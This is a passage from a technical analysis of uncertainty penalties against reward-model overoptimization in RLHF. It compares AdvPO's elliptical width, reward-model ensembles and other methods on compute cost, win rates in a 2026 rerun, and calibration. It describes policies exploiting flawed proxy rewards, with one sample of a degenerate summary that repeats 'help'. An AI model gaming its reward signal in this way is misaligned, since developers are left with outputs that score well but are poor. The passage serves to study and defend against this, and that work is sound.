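| Two more 7B models | 28 GB | Two more reward models | Two more passes through a 7B model |
| Five LoRA adapters | About 170 MB | Five adapters | Four more passes through the 7B model |
| Three linear heads | Under 0.1 MB | Almost none | A few thousand multiplications |

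The LoRA figure assumes adapters of rank 32 on two attention matrices in each of the network's 32 layers, a common arrangement. Each adapter then has 16.8 million weights, as many as M⁻¹ has entries. LoRA therefore solves the memory problem, but computation remains a problem because the network has to process every response once per adapter.

Zhang and colleagues call full ensembles impractical for large models because all the members must stay in memory during PPO, but this overstates the problem at 7 billion parameters. Training with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, so the policy and the critic together need around 224 GB. Two more frozen reward models would add about 28 GB, which would fit on the machine they used, with its eight 80 GB processors. At 70 billion parameters, each extra reward model would take 140 GB, which is a more serious obstacle.

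Training time matters more at the smaller size. Zhang and colleagues needed about a day to train a reward model and two days for PPO. Training two more ensemble members on the same machine would add two days, as long as PPO itself took.

Computing the width requires an extra pass over the training data after the reward model is trained, because the embeddings change during training. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step, and reward-model training ran for up to three epochs, so the extra pass should take roughly a ninth of the training time, or a little under three hours. The matrix arithmetic is negligible. Summing the outer products for 100,000 comparisons takes about as much computation as scoring one 480-token response.

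The pass also requires the training data, which users of someone else's reward model often lack. Training an ensemble from scratch requires preference data too, so this is a disadvantage only against methods that work without it, such as SignCert-PO or an ensemble of ready-made reward models. The publisher of a reward model could spare users the need for the data by releasing the 67 MB matrix with the weights.

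### The 2026 rerun

Ono and colleagues retested AdvPO and a UWO ensemble with newer, smaller language models. They replaced PPO with Dr.GRPO, which needs no critic because it compares each response's reward with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. They trained policies from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on TL;DR summaries and AlpacaFarm's general instructions.

Each proxy was the same size as the policy. The gold model for TL;DR policies with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters was Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. For those with 2.8 and 3 billion, it was GPT-4.1 Nano. Each ensemble again consisted of three smaller models, for example with 410 million parameters each in place of one model with 1 billion. The ensemble penalty was proportional to the standard deviation of the members' scores.

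The table shows how often, in percent, the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's reference response. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs, and entries without them come from a single run. The BSPO method keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses seen in earlier data.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
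|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 15.7 ± 0.2 | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 25.2 ± 0.4 | 35.6 ± 0.4 | 37.8 ± 0.7 | 47.9 ± 0.6 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 42.3 ± 4.0 |
| UWO ensemble | 6.1 ± 3.6 | 59.6 ± 5.3 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 ± 1.2 | 78.3 ± 0.7 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 ± 2.6 | 58.1 ± 1.0 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 ± 7.0 | 48.6 ± 0.9 |
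| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 66.0 ± 1.9 | 72.0 ± 4.2 | 91.2 ± 0.8 | 48.6 ± 2.1 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

AdvPO's clearest success is on Pythia 1B, where it raised the win rate from 21.0% to 47.0%. On Qwen 1.5B it lowered the TL;DR win rate from 66.9% to 58.1%, a difference well beyond the variation between runs. On the two larger TL;DR policies, it beat plain training by 5.5 and 0.1 points, with only one AdvPO run each.

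On AlpacaFarm, plain reinforcement learning made the policies worse than the supervised models they started from. AdvPO prevented most or all of this decline, but its policies ended within 2 points of the supervised models, so a developer would have done about as well without reinforcement learning.

The small ensemble scored lower than AdvPO in four of the six settings and slightly higher in the other two. Its worst result was on Pythia 1B, where it scored below even the supervised model. The small size of its members doesn't explain that failure, because an ensemble of three 1-billion-parameter models had a win rate of only 5.9%. In one sample, the ensemble-trained policy answered a post about a relationship with a sentence followed by the word "help" repeated many times. All three members may have learned that summaries of such posts often end with a request for help, which would be a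 shared error of the kind Eisenstein and colleagues described. A single sample can't confirm this, and AdvPO's summary of the same post also ended by repeating itself.

More preference data had a larger effect than AdvPO. With five times as many comparisons for the reward model, plain training had a win rate of 63.3% on Pythia 1B and 94.5% on Qwen 1.5B. A gold model labeled these comparisons cheaply. If humans labeled them, the extra data could easily cost more than an ensemble, so penalties remain attractive when labels are scarce.

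### How far to trust the rerun

Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by gold win rate, the same measure they report. Real developers have no gold model to tune with, so all the methods may look better than they would in practice. The setting with the highest win rate may also have come first partly by luck. If four settings were equally good and their results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the four would beat the average by about 5 points. This problem is greatest for the single-run entries, including AdvPO's results on the two larger TL;DR policies.

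The same tuning makes AdvPO's loss to plain training on Qwen 1.5B more informative, since AdvPO lost even with the best of the four ellipsoid sizes from the original experiments. All four may have been too large, because those experiments used other reward models. A size near zero should nearly reproduce plain training, so a wider search would probably have narrowed the gap.

AdvPO's results also depend on Ono and colleagues' own implementation, which they were comparing with their own method. Their rerun is still valuable because it is the only independent test of AdvPO described here, and it shows a benefit that varies widely between settings.

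### Where AdvPO's extra time comes from

Ono and colleagues measured the average time of a training step on eight processors:

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 7.54 s | 10.67 s |
| UWO ensemble | 7.48 s | 10.76 s |
| SignCert-PO | 7.47 s | 10.78 s |
| BSPO | 9.92 s | 13.37 s |
| AdvPO | 10.93 s | 16.32 s |

AdvPO's steps took 45% longer than Dr.GRPO's on Pythia and 53% longer on Qwen. Over 2,000 steps, the difference on Pythia adds up to almost two hours. The ensemble added almost no time per step, but its three members together were only slightly larger than the single reward model they replaced. Three full-size members would have tripled the scoring work.

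Computing the elliptical width can't be the cause of these figures, though they seem to contradict the claim that it takes little compute. Pythia 1B has embeddings with 2,048 entries, so M⁻¹ has 4.2 million, and each step involved 256 responses. Computing a width for all 256 would take about as much work as running the reward model on a single token. AdvPO needs even less because it does only one multiplication per batch. SignCert-PO also does arithmetic on the final embeddings of all responses, and it was as fast as plain training.

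Ono and colleagues attribute the extra time to AdvPO's "modified optimization procedures" and give no breakdown. Scoring the reference responses adds some time, but with eight responses per prompt, one reference per prompt increases the scoring work by only an eighth, and each step also includes generating the responses and updating the policy. The rest may come from the implementation, such as processors waiting for one another while they compute the average embedding of the whole batch.

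Much of this overhead looks avoidable. If the references come from the dataset, a developer can compute their embeddings once before training. For 116,000 prompts, embeddings with 2,048 16-bit entries each would take less than 0.5 GB. The sample-wise penalty needs neither references nor a batch average.

### Accuracy and calibration in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* compares ensembles with a linear head whose uncertainty is a form of the elliptical width. Some of the ensembles are made of small networks on top of a language model's embedding. Each method produces a reward and an interval around it for every response in a set of human-labeled pairs. The comparison does not involve training a policy.

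A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. A good method is often confident when it ranks the pair correctly and rarely confident when it ranks it wrongly. *RewardUQ* combines these into a ranking score:

score = CT / (W + 0.2·(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2·W)

where W is the share of pairs ranked correctly, CT the share ranked correctly with confidence, and CF the share ranked wrongly with confidence. Suppose W is 75%. A method with CT of 50% and CF of 5% scores 0.50. If the same method were confident about every pair, it would score only 0.31, and if it were never confident, it would score zero.

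The two intervals imply a lowest and highest probability that one response wins, and the calibration error measures how far the actual frequency falls outside that range. A method with extremely wide intervals has no calibration error, so the ranking score is also necessary.

*RewardUQ*'s main result is that the size and initialization of the reward model had the most meaningful effect on performance. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose pretrained models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that many would have done better with a model already tuned for reward modeling. The effect of size agrees with the evidence that Zhang and colleagues' small ensembles performed worse because their member models were small. A developer choosing between an elliptical penalty and an ensemble may gain more by first choosing a better reward model.

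The interval test may be unfair to the linear head, because the rewards of two answers to the same prompt tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the rewards are 2.0 and 1.5, each uncertain by 1 in either direction, but the difference between them is uncertain by only 0.1. The intervals overlap, so the test counts the prediction as unconfident even though every plausible head ranks the pair the same way. An interval for the difference would avoid this problem for both ensembles and the linear head.

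The larger gap is between held-out pairs and the overrated responses that a policy produces during training. A method can be well calibrated on held-out pairs and still fail on those responses, so *RewardUQ* can't show which penalty would best prevent overoptimization.

### Which errors each method misses

The width and the ensemble fail on different responses. The width depends on where the training data lie, so it can flag an unfamiliar response even if every reward model would overrate it. An ensemble would miss that response because it measures only disagreement among its members. But the width also penalizes unusual responses that are easy to judge, even when all the ensemble's members correctly score them highly.

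Ensembles can detect some errors that Zhang and colleagues' version of the width misses. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons, both responses in each pair had the same amount of the first feature. Training on these comparisons therefore doesn't change that feature's weight, and three heads might keep starting weights of −1, 0 and 2. Their predicted rewards would differ widely for a response with more of the feature, whereas the single-embedding width was only 0.07. A width based on differences between paired embeddings would also detect this error, with no extra computation.

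Errors in the embedding itself are harder to catch with little compute. If the reward model gives nearly the same final embedding to a correct legal answer and a subtly wrong one, both have nearly the same uncertainty width, and no reward head can separate them by much. Separately trained networks might represent the two answers differently and disagree about the wrong one. LoRA adapters could do this to some extent because they change the layers below the head, but several heads on one network could not. This is the best reason to train a full ensemble despite the extra compute, although members that start from the same pretrained model may all give the two answers similar embeddings.

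Neither elliptical penalties nor reward-model ensembles catch mistakes that labelers make consistently, such as preferring confident but false answers. Correcting those mistakes requires different labels, for example from people who have checked the facts.
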